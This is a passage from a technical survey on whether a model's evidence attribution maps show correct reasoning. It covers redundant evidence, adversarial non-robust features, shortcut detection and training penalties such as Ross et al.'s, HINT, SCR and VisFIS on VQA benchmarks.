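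Raghu and Pandev then tested a filter that withheld answers with unusually low visual attention, and compared it with one that used only the model's uncertainty. With the visual filter, the error rate among the remaining answers was up to 1.94 percentage points lower on MMMU-Pro but up to 1.87 points higher on MathVista. Low attention to the evidence is therefore a warning sign only if the model still needs to consult the image. They acknowledge that they measured attention without changing it, so they can't say whether keeping attention on the evidence would have prevented any errors.

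### When training outweighs the evidence

Associations learned from text can also override an image. In one error that Liu and colleagues describe, a model attended to the right part of a picture but linked the brand name "logitech" with a "nano receiver". They suspect that the two often appear together in the training text and that the image was not enough to override the association.

Raghu and Pandev give an example with two nearly identical questions about maps. The model was 90.2% confident in its correct answer about an ordinary map and 87.2% confident in a wrong answer about an altered map, so its confidence barely distinguished the two cases. The wrong answer fitted the model's prior knowledge. The right answer on the ordinary map is also weak evidence that the model used the map, because its prior knowledge would have led to the same answer.

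In the altered case, attention to the map image fell partway through the reasoning and did not recover. This drop may have led the model to rely on prior knowledge, or relying on prior knowledge may have caused the drop. The measurements don't show which came first.

### Telling the causes apart

The birth-date question shows why an evidence map can't separate these causes. The right answer is "Anna", but in each of the following cases, a model could attend to both dates at some point and still answer "Carl".

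| Cause | What the model might do | Change that should help |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | Reads Anna's birth year, 1899, as 1989 | Make the text clearer |
| Wrong selection | Writes down both birth dates, then compares Carl's, in 1903, with the date of Anna's wedding in 1921 | Remove the other dates |
| Learned association | Gives more weight to an impression that "Carl" is the older-sounding name | Replace the names |
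| Distance | Fails to combine the dates with a question 30,000 tokens later | Copy the dates into a short prompt |
| Fading attention | Forms a wrong impression during long reasoning and doesn't return to the dates | Repeat the dates before the answer |
| Faulty comparison | Picks the later date | None of the above |

A single change can address several causes of error, so an improvement may not show which one was responsible. Darkening most of a picture makes the remaining text easier to read, but it also leaves fewer items to choose from and may weaken a misleading association. The recitation experiment by Du and colleagues is easier to interpret because the model itself supplied the evidence for the short prompt, so the improvement can't have come from giving it information it couldn't extract. But the short prompt removed both the filler and the distance, and only their separate test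 with blocked filler shows that distance can hurt performance without distraction.

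## Can a model reason correctly when its evidence map looks wrong?

A model can reason correctly even when its evidence map misses what a person marked. It may have copied the information to another position, found the same fact elsewhere in the input, or drawn a sound conclusion from the absence of something. Incomplete human marks and attention sinks cause some such mismatches, but not all. The map may also be wrong, since attribution maps can change greatly while a model's outputs stay the same.

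### Information stored at commas

Transformers move information between positions, so a later layer may read a fact at a different position from where it appeared in the text. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found that language models do this with sentiment. In one test, a model with 2.8 billion parameters read short stories, such as one in which John hates parties, Mark loves them, and both are invited to a gala. The model then had to predict whether John feels "excited" or "nervous".

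To find where the model stored each person's attitude, researchers replaced some of its internal vectors with vectors from a story with the opposite attitudes. They then measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the right word.

| Vectors replaced | Change in preference for the right word |
|---|---|
| The phrases about parties, with their commas | −75% |
| The phrases without their commas | −38% |
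| The commas alone | −37% |

The commas mattered about as much as the words before them. In a version with full stops, replacing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of replacing the phrases. That ratio rose to 1.15 when 22 tokens of irrelevant text followed each phrase.

Tigges and colleagues also tested film reviews that contained commas and that the model had classified correctly. Removing the sentiment information from every position lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Removing it from the commas alone lowered accuracy to 82%, nearly half as large a drop.

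If a model judges a film by the reviewer's adjectives but stores the sentiment at a comma, a heat map of a later layer could highlight the comma. Masking words in the input is less likely to mislead, because hiding the adjectives also removes the sentiment stored at the comma. An attention map can be even less informative, since some transformers track brackets while attending to every position equally.

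Tigges and colleagues kept the attention weights fixed in the story experiment so that the model couldn't shift attention away from the altered commas. The experiment therefore shows where the model got the information, but not whether it could have done the task without the commas.

### Models that restate the question

Reasoning models can also move information by restating it in their output. A model might begin its answer to the birth-date question with "Anna was born in 1899 and Carl in 1903", then compare the years in its own sentence while barely attending to the passage.

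Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Echoes as Anchors* that three open reasoning models restated the question at the start of 71% to 86% of their solutions to school mathematics problems. In the last layer of one of these models, which has 8 billion parameters, an average of 13.7% of attention went to the solution's own opening when the solution was correct, compared with 10.4% when it was wrong. Attention to the original question hardly differed, at 5.8% for correct solutions and 5.5% for wrong ones, so an auditor who measured only that would have missed most of the difference.

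At the start, the model attended *more* to the original question in solutions that turned out wrong. The difference was statistically significant at 22 of the first 32 tokens. But the restatements averaged about 219 tokens, so the model was usually still restating the question at that point, and the result doesn't show which version it used to solve the problem.

Hao and colleagues also took failed solutions that never restated the question, cut them off halfway and let the models continue, either directly or after the inserted words "now I need to look back at the question again:". The added words raised accuracy from 15.9% to 26.2% for one reasoning model and from 21.3% to 29.3% for another, but made no difference to a model without reasoning training. This experiment is good evidence that returning to the question can help, but it doesn't test whether the models relied on restatements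 in the solutions they got right.

A model's restatement of a passage can reliably replace the passage only if it is accurate. If the model copied 1899 as 1989, it could attend closely to its own sentence and still get the answer wrong. An auditor should therefore compare the restatement with the passage before treating low attention to the passage as a false alarm.

### Two copies of the same date

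Redundant evidence can make a map look wrong even when the model uses all of it. Suppose a passage gives Anna's birth date twice and Carl's once. The model assigns probability 1 to its answer if the input includes Carl's date and at least one copy of Anna's. Otherwise, it assigns equal probability to the two possible answers.

Masking either copy of Anna's date changes nothing, because the other copy is still there. Leave-one-out therefore gives both copies a score of zero, and the map shows only Carl's date. Masking both copies lowers the model's confidence from 1 to 0.5.

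| Evidence | Leave-one-out score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's date, first copy | 0 | 1/12 |
| Anna's date, second copy | 0 | 1/12 |
| Carl's date | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Each date's Shapley value is the average amount it raises confidence across the six orders in which the three dates can be added. Each copy of Anna's date raises confidence in only one order, when it comes after Carl's date and before the other copy, so its value is $\tfrac16\times\tfrac12=\tfrac1{12}$. Carl's date raises confidence in the four orders where at least one copy of Anna's comes before it, so its value is $\tfrac46\times\tfrac12=\tfrac13$. Even Shapley values give Carl's date twice as much credit as both copies of Anna's together, although the comparison depends equally on both people's dates.

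Philosophers call an event overdetermined when it has several causes, each sufficient on its own. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a house burned down by a simultaneous grease fire and lightning strike. Preventing only one of them would not have saved the house. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that experiments on neural networks systematically miss such causes when they remove one component at a time. This problem can therefore affect both a map of the input and a search for important attention heads.

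When an input contains two copies of the evidence, some attribution methods highlight only one. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) tested images with two patches, either of which was enough for the model's prediction. Extremal perturbation tended to highlight only one patch. Most of the other methods highlighted both, but at least one of them also highlighted a patch that had no effect on the output. A map that highlights both copies may therefore still be inaccurate. Masking all the copies together is a better check, provided the auditor knows where they are.

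### Answers with nothing to mark

If someone asks whether a dog barks in a recording and no dog does, the correct answer depends on the whole recording rather than any particular half second. Accuracy alone is a poor test of whether a model used that evidence. *TRACE* cites earlier benchmarks on which some models did about as well when noise replaced the audio, and a model that always answered "no" would be right about every absent sound.

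A network can nevertheless learn to check for absence. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, trained a small one to decide whether an image contained a green pixel. Its score for "no green pixel" worked roughly like this:

$$s=a\,r-b\,g$$

Here $r$ is the network's response to red and blue pixels, $g$ is its response to green ones, and $a$ and $b$ are positive weights. When there is no green pixel, $g$ is zero, so all the credit goes to the red and blue pixels and the map highlights them, even though they don't help distinguish the two kinds of image. The network is correctly checking for green, but the map makes it look as if it is using a shortcut.

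To reveal the model's check for a green pixel, Hesse and colleagues calculated the attribution for "no green pixel" on an image that contained one. The green pixel got a negative score because it counted against that answer. An auditor could test an audio model the same way, by adding a bark to the recording and checking whether the bark counts against "no dog".

Language models often have difficulty with questions about what is absent from a text, so when the evidence map looks wrong on such a question, the reasoning may be wrong too. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gives models a document and a shortened copy, then asks what is missing. It suggests that models struggle partly because they can attend to words but not to a gap. Marking each gap with a placeholder consistently improved their results.

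A map of the evidence in a passage can't show knowledge stored in the model. If the question is whether Anna was born before the First World War began, the passage gives her birth year, 1899, but the model has to remember that the war began in 1914. Even a perfect map of the passage would show only half of the comparison. An auditor can check whether the model knows the other date by asking it when the war began, although a correct reply wouldn't prove that it used that date in its answer.

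### Useful patterns that people can't see

People also leave out features they can't see, even when those features predict the answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) studied such features using adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that make a classifier give a wrong answer. They might take a picture of a dog, change it imperceptibly until a classifier called it a cat, and label it "cat". They then trained a new classifier only on images like this and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

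| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|
| Ordinary images with correct labels | 95.3% |
| Altered images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Altered images, same new label for every image of a class | 43.7% |

The task has ten classes, so guessing would give 10%. In the last row's training set, every dog might be labeled "cat". A classifier that learned what dogs look like would call real dogs cats and score close to zero. To reach 43.7%, the trained classifier must have used patterns that people don't notice in the altered images but that also occur in ordinary pictures of cats. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features, because they are useful on ordinary images but tiny changes to an image can reverse them.

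Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objected that the tiny changes might also contain faint traces of features that people do recognise. Goh calculated that these traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the version with randomly chosen labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, acknowledged the problem but replied that they had designed the version with fixed labels to rule it out, because any recognisable features in it point to the wrong label. They also accepted that some adversarial examples come from faults in a particular model and involve no useful features.

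Whether using such features counts as reasoning correctly is a separate dispute. Ilyas and colleagues argue that to a classifier, a tail or an ear is no more natural than any other equally predictive feature. On this view, the evidence people mark is only part of the evidence available. It also follows that when a model depends on these features, an explanation can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model, so a map that matched the human marks would be less accurate than one that looked strange.

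The main counterargument is that a feature can predict the answer for the wrong reason. Engstrom and colleagues describe a model that associates green backgrounds with frogs. This would help on many pictures, but the model would also call a horse on grass a frog. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes non-robust features tied to meaningful patterns from those that are artifacts of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the question of whether people would use these features if they could recognise them.

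When a model relies on a feature that experts didn't mark, whether it reasoned correctly depends on why that feature predicts the answer. Suppose a model detects lung disease from a faint texture that doctors can't see. If the disease causes the texture, the model may have found better evidence than the doctors marked. If the texture comes from a scanner used mainly for very ill patients, the model is using a shortcut. The model's evidence map and its accuracy at a hospital with that scanner could be the same in both cases, so neither can show which explanation is right.

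### Telling a false alarm from a shortcut

An auditor can distinguish the two by changing the unmarked feature without changing the correct answer. If the model's answer changes, it was relying at least partly on a shortcut. Suppose the map for the birth-date question highlights the names. The auditor can give the person born in 1899 a less famous name and leave both dates unchanged. A model that compares the dates will still choose that person, while one that relies on fame may switch.

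By this test, the invisible patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied are shortcuts for recognising animals, since reversing them changes the classifier's answer but not the animal. The lung texture is harder to judge because the disease may cause it. If so, removing it also removes real evidence, and the model could reasonably change its answer. The auditor could instead add the scanner's texture to images from healthy patients and check whether the model then reports disease.

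Zhang, Li and Du (2026), in *Right Answers, Inconsistent Evidence*, apply a similar test to recordings made by mixing separate sounds. They delete each sound in turn and record the model's score for "present" minus its score for "absent". If the model can tell that a sound is there, every version containing the sound should score higher than the version without it:

$$H=\min(m_{\text{full}},\,m_{\text{other}})-m_{\text{target}}>0$$

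Here $m_{\text{full}}$ is the score for the whole recording, $m_{\text{target}}$ is the score without the sound in question, and $m_{\text{other}}$ is the lowest score after deleting any one of the other sounds. The first row below is an invented example of a false alarm, and the second is a real result from Qwen3-Omni, the most accurate model in the study.

| Question | Whole recording | Without the sound in question | Without the other sound | $H$ |
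|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a cat? (with a car horn) | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Is there a creaking door? (with footsteps) | 3.63 | 2.87 | 0.88 | −1.99 |

In both cases, deleting the other sound has the larger effect, so a map that showed only the size of each effect would highlight the wrong sound. But deleting the horn makes the model more confident that there is a cat, probably because the cat is easier to hear. Deleting the footsteps makes it much less confident that there is a door, even though the door still creaks. Its confidence falls below what it is when the creak is deleted and the footsteps remain.

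Across eight models, 6.3% of 18,911 correct answers failed this test. A test that only deleted the sound in question would have missed 42.5% of those failures. Zhang and colleagues then changed the background sounds in a follow-up with three models. Answers with this fault failed again 35.5% of the time. The rate was 11.7% for answers where the scores were in the right order but the model still got some edited version wrong. The fault therefore carries over to new recordings, although the test doesn't show what causes it inside the model.

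The same kind of test can reveal a shortcut that the map doesn't show. Hesse and colleagues built a set of skin images in which every harmless growth had a coloured patch beside it and no cancerous one did. They trained a classifier to keep its attribution off the patches. The share of attribution on the patches fell from 40% to 8%, and the classifier identified 88% of cancers in images without patches. When they added patches to images of cancers, it identified only 17%. It had learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of cancer, which the map of a cancer image couldn't show because there was no patch to highlight.

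## Does training a model to use the right evidence make it reason correctly?

Training a model to use the right evidence can stop it from relying on a known shortcut, but it doesn't ensure that the model combines the evidence correctly. A higher score after such training may not come from using better evidence. In experiments published in 2020, models that answer questions about pictures improved just as much when researchers trained them to rely on random parts of the picture as when they trained them to rely on the relevant parts. Later methods scored higher when the relevant parts were marked accurately, usually by a few percentage points.

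### A penalty for using the wrong inputs

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, start with a mask, $A$, that marks the inputs that should *not* matter. $A_{nd}$ is 1 if input $d$ should be irrelevant in training example $n$, and 0 otherwise. For a horse photograph with a source tag, a person would put 1s over the tag. The model then learns by minimising

$$L=L_{\text{answers}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{reasons}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{size}}$$

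where

$$L_{\text{answers}}=-\sum_{n,k}y_{nk}\log p_{nk},\qquad L_{\text{reasons}}=\sum_{n,d}A_{nd}\Bigl(\sum_k\frac{\partial\log p_{nk}}{\partial x_{nd}}\Bigr)^2,\qquad L_{\text{size}}=\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where $y_{nk}$ is 1 if $k$ is the correct class and 0 otherwise, and $p_{nk}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $k$. The second term measures how strongly the sum of the log-probabilities over all classes responds to a tiny change in each input. Multiplying by the mask removes the permitted inputs, and squaring penalizes a strong response whether the sum rises or falls. The third term keeps the model's parameters, $\theta$, small. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the last two terms.

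Suppose a classifier tells horses from dogs using one input for the animal's shape and one for the source tag. Both inputs equal 1 in a horse photograph. One model gives the shape a weight of 3 and the tag a weight of 0, and another does the reverse. Both give "horse" a probability of $p\approx0.95$, so their first and third terms are the same. With two classes, the gradient inside the second term is $(1-2p)$ times the tag's weight. This is 0 for the first model and about −2.7 for the second, so the second model's loss is about $7.4\lambda_1$ higher, and training now favours the model that uses the shape.

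Ross and colleagues could have rewarded large gradients on relevant inputs instead. But gradients can be small even for inputs that matter, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

$\lambda_1$ is also hard to choose. Developers usually pick such settings by measuring accuracy on held-out data, but if those data contain the same shortcut, this favours models that use it. Ross and colleagues suggest making the first two terms roughly equal in size. If $\lambda_1$ is far too large, the answers have too little effect on training, and the model does no better than guessing.

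### Coloured squares and decoy digits

Their first experiment used images of 5 × 5 pixels in four colours. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the middle three pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. A network could therefore classify every image by either the corners or the top row, but without a penalty it always learned the corner rule.

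When Ross and colleagues marked the corners as forbidden, the network switched to using the top row. They had to mark about 1,000 images, or 5% of the dataset, but only 50 if every training step included the marked images.

The second experiment used handwritten digits. A small network normally got 96% of test digits right. Ross and colleagues then added a grey square to a random corner of each image. The square's shade revealed the digit during training but was random in the test. Training accuracy rose to 99.6%, and test accuracy fell to 55%. Penalising the network for using the squares restored test accuracy to its normal level.

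Another version of the method needs no marks. It trains one model, forbids the inputs with the largest gradients, trains a second model, and repeats. On the digits, one repetition was enough to recover normal accuracy, although later models sometimes relied on the grey squares again. The method produces several accurate models that use different evidence, and an expert still has to decide which one is right for good reasons.

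### What the penalty leaves free

The penalty discourages the use of some inputs but doesn't constrain how the model combines the others. For the birth-date question, a developer could penalize the use of everything except the two dates. If everyone in the training data was born in the twentieth century, a model that compares only the last two digits of the years would get almost every answer right and incur no penalty. But it would wrongly say that Carl, born in 1903, is older than Anna, born in 1899, because 03 is less than 99.

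The coloured squares have the same problem. Over a wide range of settings, the network used both the corners and the top row. It might have required both patterns or accepted either one. Every image in the dataset had both patterns or neither, so the two rules would give the same answers.

Ross and colleagues define "right for the right reasons" more strictly than their penalty can enforce. By their definition, a model's rules must also generalise well and agree with expert knowledge. The first term of the loss penalises rules that fail on the training data, but it can't penalise a faulty rule that happens to work on every training example.

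Training a model to keep its attribution off forbidden inputs may not fully stop it from using them. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in the input, so a model can have a small gradient at a source tag and still respond when the whole tag is removed. Hesse and colleagues trained a skin-cancer classifier to keep its attribution off coloured patches, but it had learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of cancer.

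### Penalties for groups, influence and deeper layers

Training a model to ignore a region of an image doesn't help when the right and wrong evidence occupy the same pixels. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) gave each handwritten digit its own colour in the training images and inverted the colours in the test images. An ordinary network relied on colour and classified only 0.2% of the test images correctly. Masking the coloured pixels would not have solved the problem, because they also form the shape of the digit.

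Their solution uses contextual decomposition, which splits a network's output into the contribution of a chosen group of inputs and the contribution of everything else. They penalised only the contributions of single pixels, which carry colour but no shape. Accuracy rose to 31.0%, while the penalty from Ross and colleagues left it at 0.2%. Their penalty constrains how the network combines its inputs, because it discourages reliance on individual pixels. But it only partly worked, since accuracy remained far below the 97.2% that the same method reached on the digits with grey squares.

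Rieger and colleagues also tested words that revealed whether a film review was positive or negative. In one version, "she" appeared only in positive training reviews and "he" only in negative ones. Penalising the model for relying on these pronouns raised its accuracy from 64.2% to 78.0% on test sentences that contained them.

In one set of skin-cancer images, about half the harmless growths had a coloured patch nearby. Penalising the model for relying on the patches raised its F1 score on images without patches from 0.56 to 0.61. The much simpler remedy of leaving images with patches out of the training data did almost as well, with a score of 0.59.

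People may also disagree about which evidence is right. Using data on whether defendants reoffended, Rieger and colleagues trained a network to rely more on race. Among Black defendants who did not reoffend, the share it recommended for jail fell from 47% to 39%. Hiding race lowered the share only to 44%, perhaps because other facts, such as age, mean different things for different groups. A developer who forbade the use of race would have excluded the model that wrongly recommended jail for the fewest of these defendants.

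Contextual decomposition needs custom rules for each type of layer. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), which proposes a competing method, warns that this may make it difficult or impossible to use with attention-based networks. Current language models are attention-based.

Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021), in *Right for Better Reasons*, add influence functions, which estimate how a small change to a training example would change the model. Their penalty multiplies an input's influence by its gradient. They tested this penalty on photographs of horses and dogs, where the forbidden region contained the source tag, and on healthy and infected leaves, where the forbidden region was the background. They scrambled either the forbidden region or everything else to find out what each classifier used. The table shows accuracy (%).

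| Images | Scrambled part | No penalty | Ross penalty | Influence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses and dogs | Forbidden region | 71 | 81 | 84 |
| Horses and dogs | Everything else | 74 | 65 | 76 |
| Leaves | Forbidden region | 50 | 54 | 62 |
| Leaves | Everything else | 70 | 54 | 51 |

A classifier that ignores the forbidden region should score about 50% when only that region is intact. On the leaves, the classifier trained with the influence penalty did so, but it was right only 62% of the time when it had to rely on the leaf. On the horses and dogs, the classifier still scored 76% from the forbidden region alone, slightly more than before the penalty. Shao and colleagues consider this a success because it scored higher, 84%, without the region. But it had apparently learned to use the animal while still using the tag, even though the tag no longer stood out in their example heat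 maps.

A shortcut can also remain in deeper layers. Zhang, Williams and Toni (2024), in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, added text tags to chest X-rays that revealed whether the patient had pneumonia. Under each of the two earlier penalties, one of the three network designs performed well with the original tags but not with swapped ones. Under their alternative, which penalises activity at the tag's position in several layers, all three designs did about as well with the swapped tags as with the original ones.

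Training a model to use the right evidence requires someone to mark that evidence. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) covers explanatory interactive machine learning, in which people inspect a model's explanations and correct them as it learns. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020) is one example of this approach. Shao and colleagues only simulated the corrections, and they note that their method can't handle feedback such as "colour is irrelevant".

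These methods have mostly helped with shortcuts that researchers already knew about and could identify. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, likewise reports that many remedies for shortcuts require someone to detect the shortcut first.

### Training on the wrong regions

Questions about ordinary photographs are a harder test because nobody can list every shortcut a model might use. Two methods, HINT and SCR, therefore trained models to rely on the parts of a picture that people had marked as relevant. Both methods improved results, and Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether the marks were responsible.

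Both methods take a model that can already answer questions and train it further on examples with marked evidence. They measure how sensitive an answer $a$ is to a region $v_i$ by adding up the gradients for all the numbers that describe the region:

$$S(a,v_i)=\bigl(\nabla_{v_i}P(a\mid \mathcal I,\mathcal Q)\bigr)^{\top}\mathbf 1$$

Here $\mathcal I$ is the image, $\mathcal Q$ is the question and $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. HINT penalises the model when ranking the regions by sensitivity gives a different order from the human maps that Das and colleagues collected. SCR penalises the model if an unmarked region matters more to the correct answer than a marked one. It adds a penalty if the region that matters most to the correct answer matters even more to a wrong answer.

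The test was VQA-CPv2, a dataset in which the most common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing. A model that relies on the most common training answers should therefore do badly. The baseline model scored 40.1%. Shrestha and colleagues ran HINT and SCR with the human marks, with the marks reversed so that the least important regions became the most important, and with random marks.

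| Regions the model learned to use | HINT (%) | SCR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by people | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Human marks reversed | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, the same throughout training | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn on every pass | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The differences between the versions of each method were not statistically significant. Even when the random regions kept changing, so the model could not learn to use any of them consistently, it improved as much as it did with human marks.

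Shrestha and colleagues then removed the regions altogether. They added a penalty that pushes the model's score for every possible answer towards zero, whether the answer is right or wrong:

$$L=\text{BCE}(P,\,y)+\lambda\,\text{BCE}(P,\,\mathbf 0)$$

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) measures how far the model's scores $P$ are from a target. The first target, $y$, is the correct answer, and the second is a score of zero for every answer. Applying the extra penalty to just 1% of the training examples gave 48.9%.

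### Forgetting to say "no"

The improvement came mostly from weakening the model's tendency to answer "no", which was more common than "yes" in the training data but less common in the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of the yes-or-no answers in training are "no" and 70% in the test are "yes". A model that always answers "no" would get 30% right in the test. If it lost that tendency and picked between the two answers at random, it would get 50% right without using the picture.

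The results for different types of answers fit this explanation.

| Training | Yes or no (%) | Number (%) | Other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41.1 | 12.0 | 47.2 |
| HINT, human marks | 65.2 | 13.8 | 47.5 |
| HINT, fixed random marks | 66.9 | 13.8 | 46.9 |
| SCR, human marks | 70.3 | 11.5 | 48.0 |
| SCR, fixed random marks | 74.7 | 12.2 | 45.1 |
| Penalty without regions | 69.8 | 11.3 | 47.8 |

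Nearly all the improvement was in yes-or-no questions. Counting questions, which should benefit most from looking at the right objects, hardly improved. With random marks, SCR got 74.7% of yes-or-no questions right, which is better than random guessing. The model may have started answering "yes" more often, or it may have used information in the picture that the habit had previously overridden.

On the "other" questions, SCR did 2.9 points better with human marks than with random ones, a gap that is not visible in the overall scores. But the penalty without regions did almost as well as the human marks, so the gap may come from the random marks doing harm.

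Accuracy on the training data fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and 75.9% with SCR. On VQAv2, where the habits are the same in training and testing, both methods lowered accuracy on new questions from 64.4% to 61.3%. Shrestha and colleagues argue that a model that truly used the right regions would not lose so much training accuracy. The drop in training accuracy is weaker evidence than the random marks, because a model that gives up a shortcut may lose training accuracy even if its reasoning improves.

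The human marks had some effect on which regions the models used. With HINT, the rank correlation between the model's sensitivities and the human maps rose from 0.01 to 0.10. But only 29.76% of HINT's correct answers and 19.78% of SCR's were properly grounded, meaning the most influential region was among the three most relevant. The slight improvement in the match with human evidence made no measurable difference to overall accuracy.

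Even a real improvement on VQA-CPv2 would show only that a model had stopped relying on one shortcut. *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (2022) points out that the test changes only the link between a type of question and its usual answers, so a model could still rely on others.

### When human marks beat random ones

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, accepted the criticism and designed a method that did depend on accurate marks. It minimises

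$$\lambda_1L_{\text{task}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{suff}}+\lambda_3L_{\text{unc}}+\lambda_4L_{\text{align}}+\lambda_5L_{\text{inv}}$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers. The second trains the model to answer correctly from the marked regions alone, and the third trains it to be unsure when it receives only the unmarked ones. The fourth brings the model's attribution closer to the human marks, and the fifth, like the penalty from Ross and colleagues, discourages attribution to unmarked regions.

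They tested it on three datasets, again with common answers that differed between training and testing. CLEVR-XAI contains computer-generated shapes with exact marks, while GQA and VQA-HAT use photographs. The table shows accuracy (%) on the shifted tests.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Answers, with random regions hidden | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
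| VisFIS with human or exact marks | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS with random marks | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

Accurate marks improved performance on all three datasets, and random marks hurt it. Training with the HINT and SCR objectives did no better than training without marks, which agrees with what Shrestha and colleagues found.

But the gap between accurate and random marks overstates how much the accurate ones helped. Training on random marks makes a VisFIS model unsure when it receives useful evidence and confident when it doesn't, so it is unsurprising that it scores below the baseline. Hiding random regions is a fairer comparison. On CLEVR-XAI, requiring the right answer from the marked regions alone improved accuracy by 4.1 points, while doing the same with random regions improved it by 2.3, so more than half of the gain did not depend on the marks. The full method also helped LXMERT,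 a stronger model, less. It raised LXMERT's accuracy on the shifted CLEVR-XAI test from 73.8% to 74.8%.

In the chest X-ray experiments, Zhang and colleagues also tried random marks, and two of their three networks then relied on the text tags. But the marks did not have to be perfect, since those from a model trained on a small, clean set of X-rays worked well.

### Evidence match did not explain the improvement

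The VisFIS results do not show that matching the marked evidence more closely makes a model better. On CLEVR-XAI, the rank correlation between attributions and the marks was 0.29 for the baseline. Training with only the alignment term raised it to 0.37, and accuracy on the shifted test rose to 41.6%. The full method had the best accuracy, 43.8%, but its correlation was 0.23, below the baseline's.

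Ying and colleagues then examined 4 million individual predictions. When an explanation scored well on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, ERASER's measures of faithfulness, the chance of a right answer rose from about 12.5% for the worst matches to about 90% for the best. When the explanation was unfaithful, how close the match was had almost no relationship with accuracy.

This is some of the best evidence that a match can be informative when the attribution is accurate. But it concerns right answers, which a model can reach by a faulty rule. Ying and colleagues also caution that the relationship may not be causal.

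They next tested whether measures of "right reasons" predict how well a model does on shifted data. The measures were accuracy when the model sees only the marked regions, uncertainty when it sees only the unmarked ones, and stability when the unmarked regions change. Accuracy on ordinary test data correlated with accuracy on the shifted data at 0.863. Adding the three measures gave 0.852, so they did not improve the prediction. To find out whether a model will cope with a particular change, a developer would do better to test it on data with that change. Ying and colleagues note that, for text classifiers, Joshi and colleagues proposed judging this kind of training on several types of shifted data.

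### Marks on objects the model never received

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, give another reason earlier methods achieved so little. These models receive only descriptions of the objects that a separate program detects in the photograph, and that program often misses or mislabels the object that matters. Only 30% of the GQA training questions in their experiments came with all the visual information needed to answer them. If the program described a cow as something else, training the model to rely on that description won't teach it to recognise cows.

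The marks were inaccurate too. Researchers had transferred them from the photograph to the detected objects by position, so an irrelevant object near the right place also counted as evidence. Each question had an average of 5.4 marked objects, but only 2.6 also matched the evidence in content.

Reich and Schultz corrected the relevant objects in the training data and repeated the comparison. The table shows how many points each method added on a shifted GQA test over a model trained on the same inputs without marks. They included only test questions for which the program had detected all the relevant information.

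| Method | Original objects, marked by position | Corrected objects, marked by position | Corrected objects, marked by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention alignment | −0.7 | +1.5 | +3.6 |
| HINT | −1.1 | +0.9 | +1.6 |
| SCR | +0.2 | +1.4 | +1.8 |
| VisFIS | +1.7 | +3.9 | +6.3 |

Attention alignment trains the model's attention weights to match the marks. Ying and colleagues had abandoned it after disappointing early experiments, but here it achieved higher accuracy than HINT and SCR. A closer match to the marks would not have been enough to show that the method worked, because attention weights can change without changing what a model relies on. The higher accuracy is more persuasive evidence.

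The last two columns differ only in the accuracy of the marks, so comparing them is a weaker version of the random-mark control. More accurate marks added more than 2 points for attention alignment and VisFIS but less than 1 point for HINT and SCR, so it remains unclear how much of the effect of HINT and SCR comes from the marks. Correcting the objects without using any marks added 6.6 points, more than any method added afterwards.

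The same corrections did not consistently help on VQA-HAT. Some methods improved the models' use of relevant regions without reliably improving their answers. VQA-HAT's questions often need common sense, and its evidence is a blurry map instead of a list of objects, so it is harder to say what the model should have received.

### Right evidence, wrong answer

Using the right evidence and reasoning about it are separate requirements in the framework proposed by Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*. On an ideal test, a right answer would require both:

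$$\text{right answer}\;\rightarrow\;\text{correct reasoning}\wedge\text{right evidence}$$

A model can therefore use better evidence without answering better, if its reasoning is still faulty. Existing tests are far from this ideal. A standard model's answers on a shifted GQA test divided as follows.

| Evidence | Right answers (% of all) | Wrong answers (% of all) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant objects | 14.9 | 8.5 |
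| Other | 29.7 | 46.9 |

The model was right 64% of the time when it relied on the relevant objects and 39% of the time when it didn't. Still, it gave two thirds of its right answers without relying on those objects. Reich and Schultz treat all of these answers as shortcuts. That is probably too strict, because a model that reasons soundly can have an evidence map that looks wrong, for instance when the same fact appears twice.

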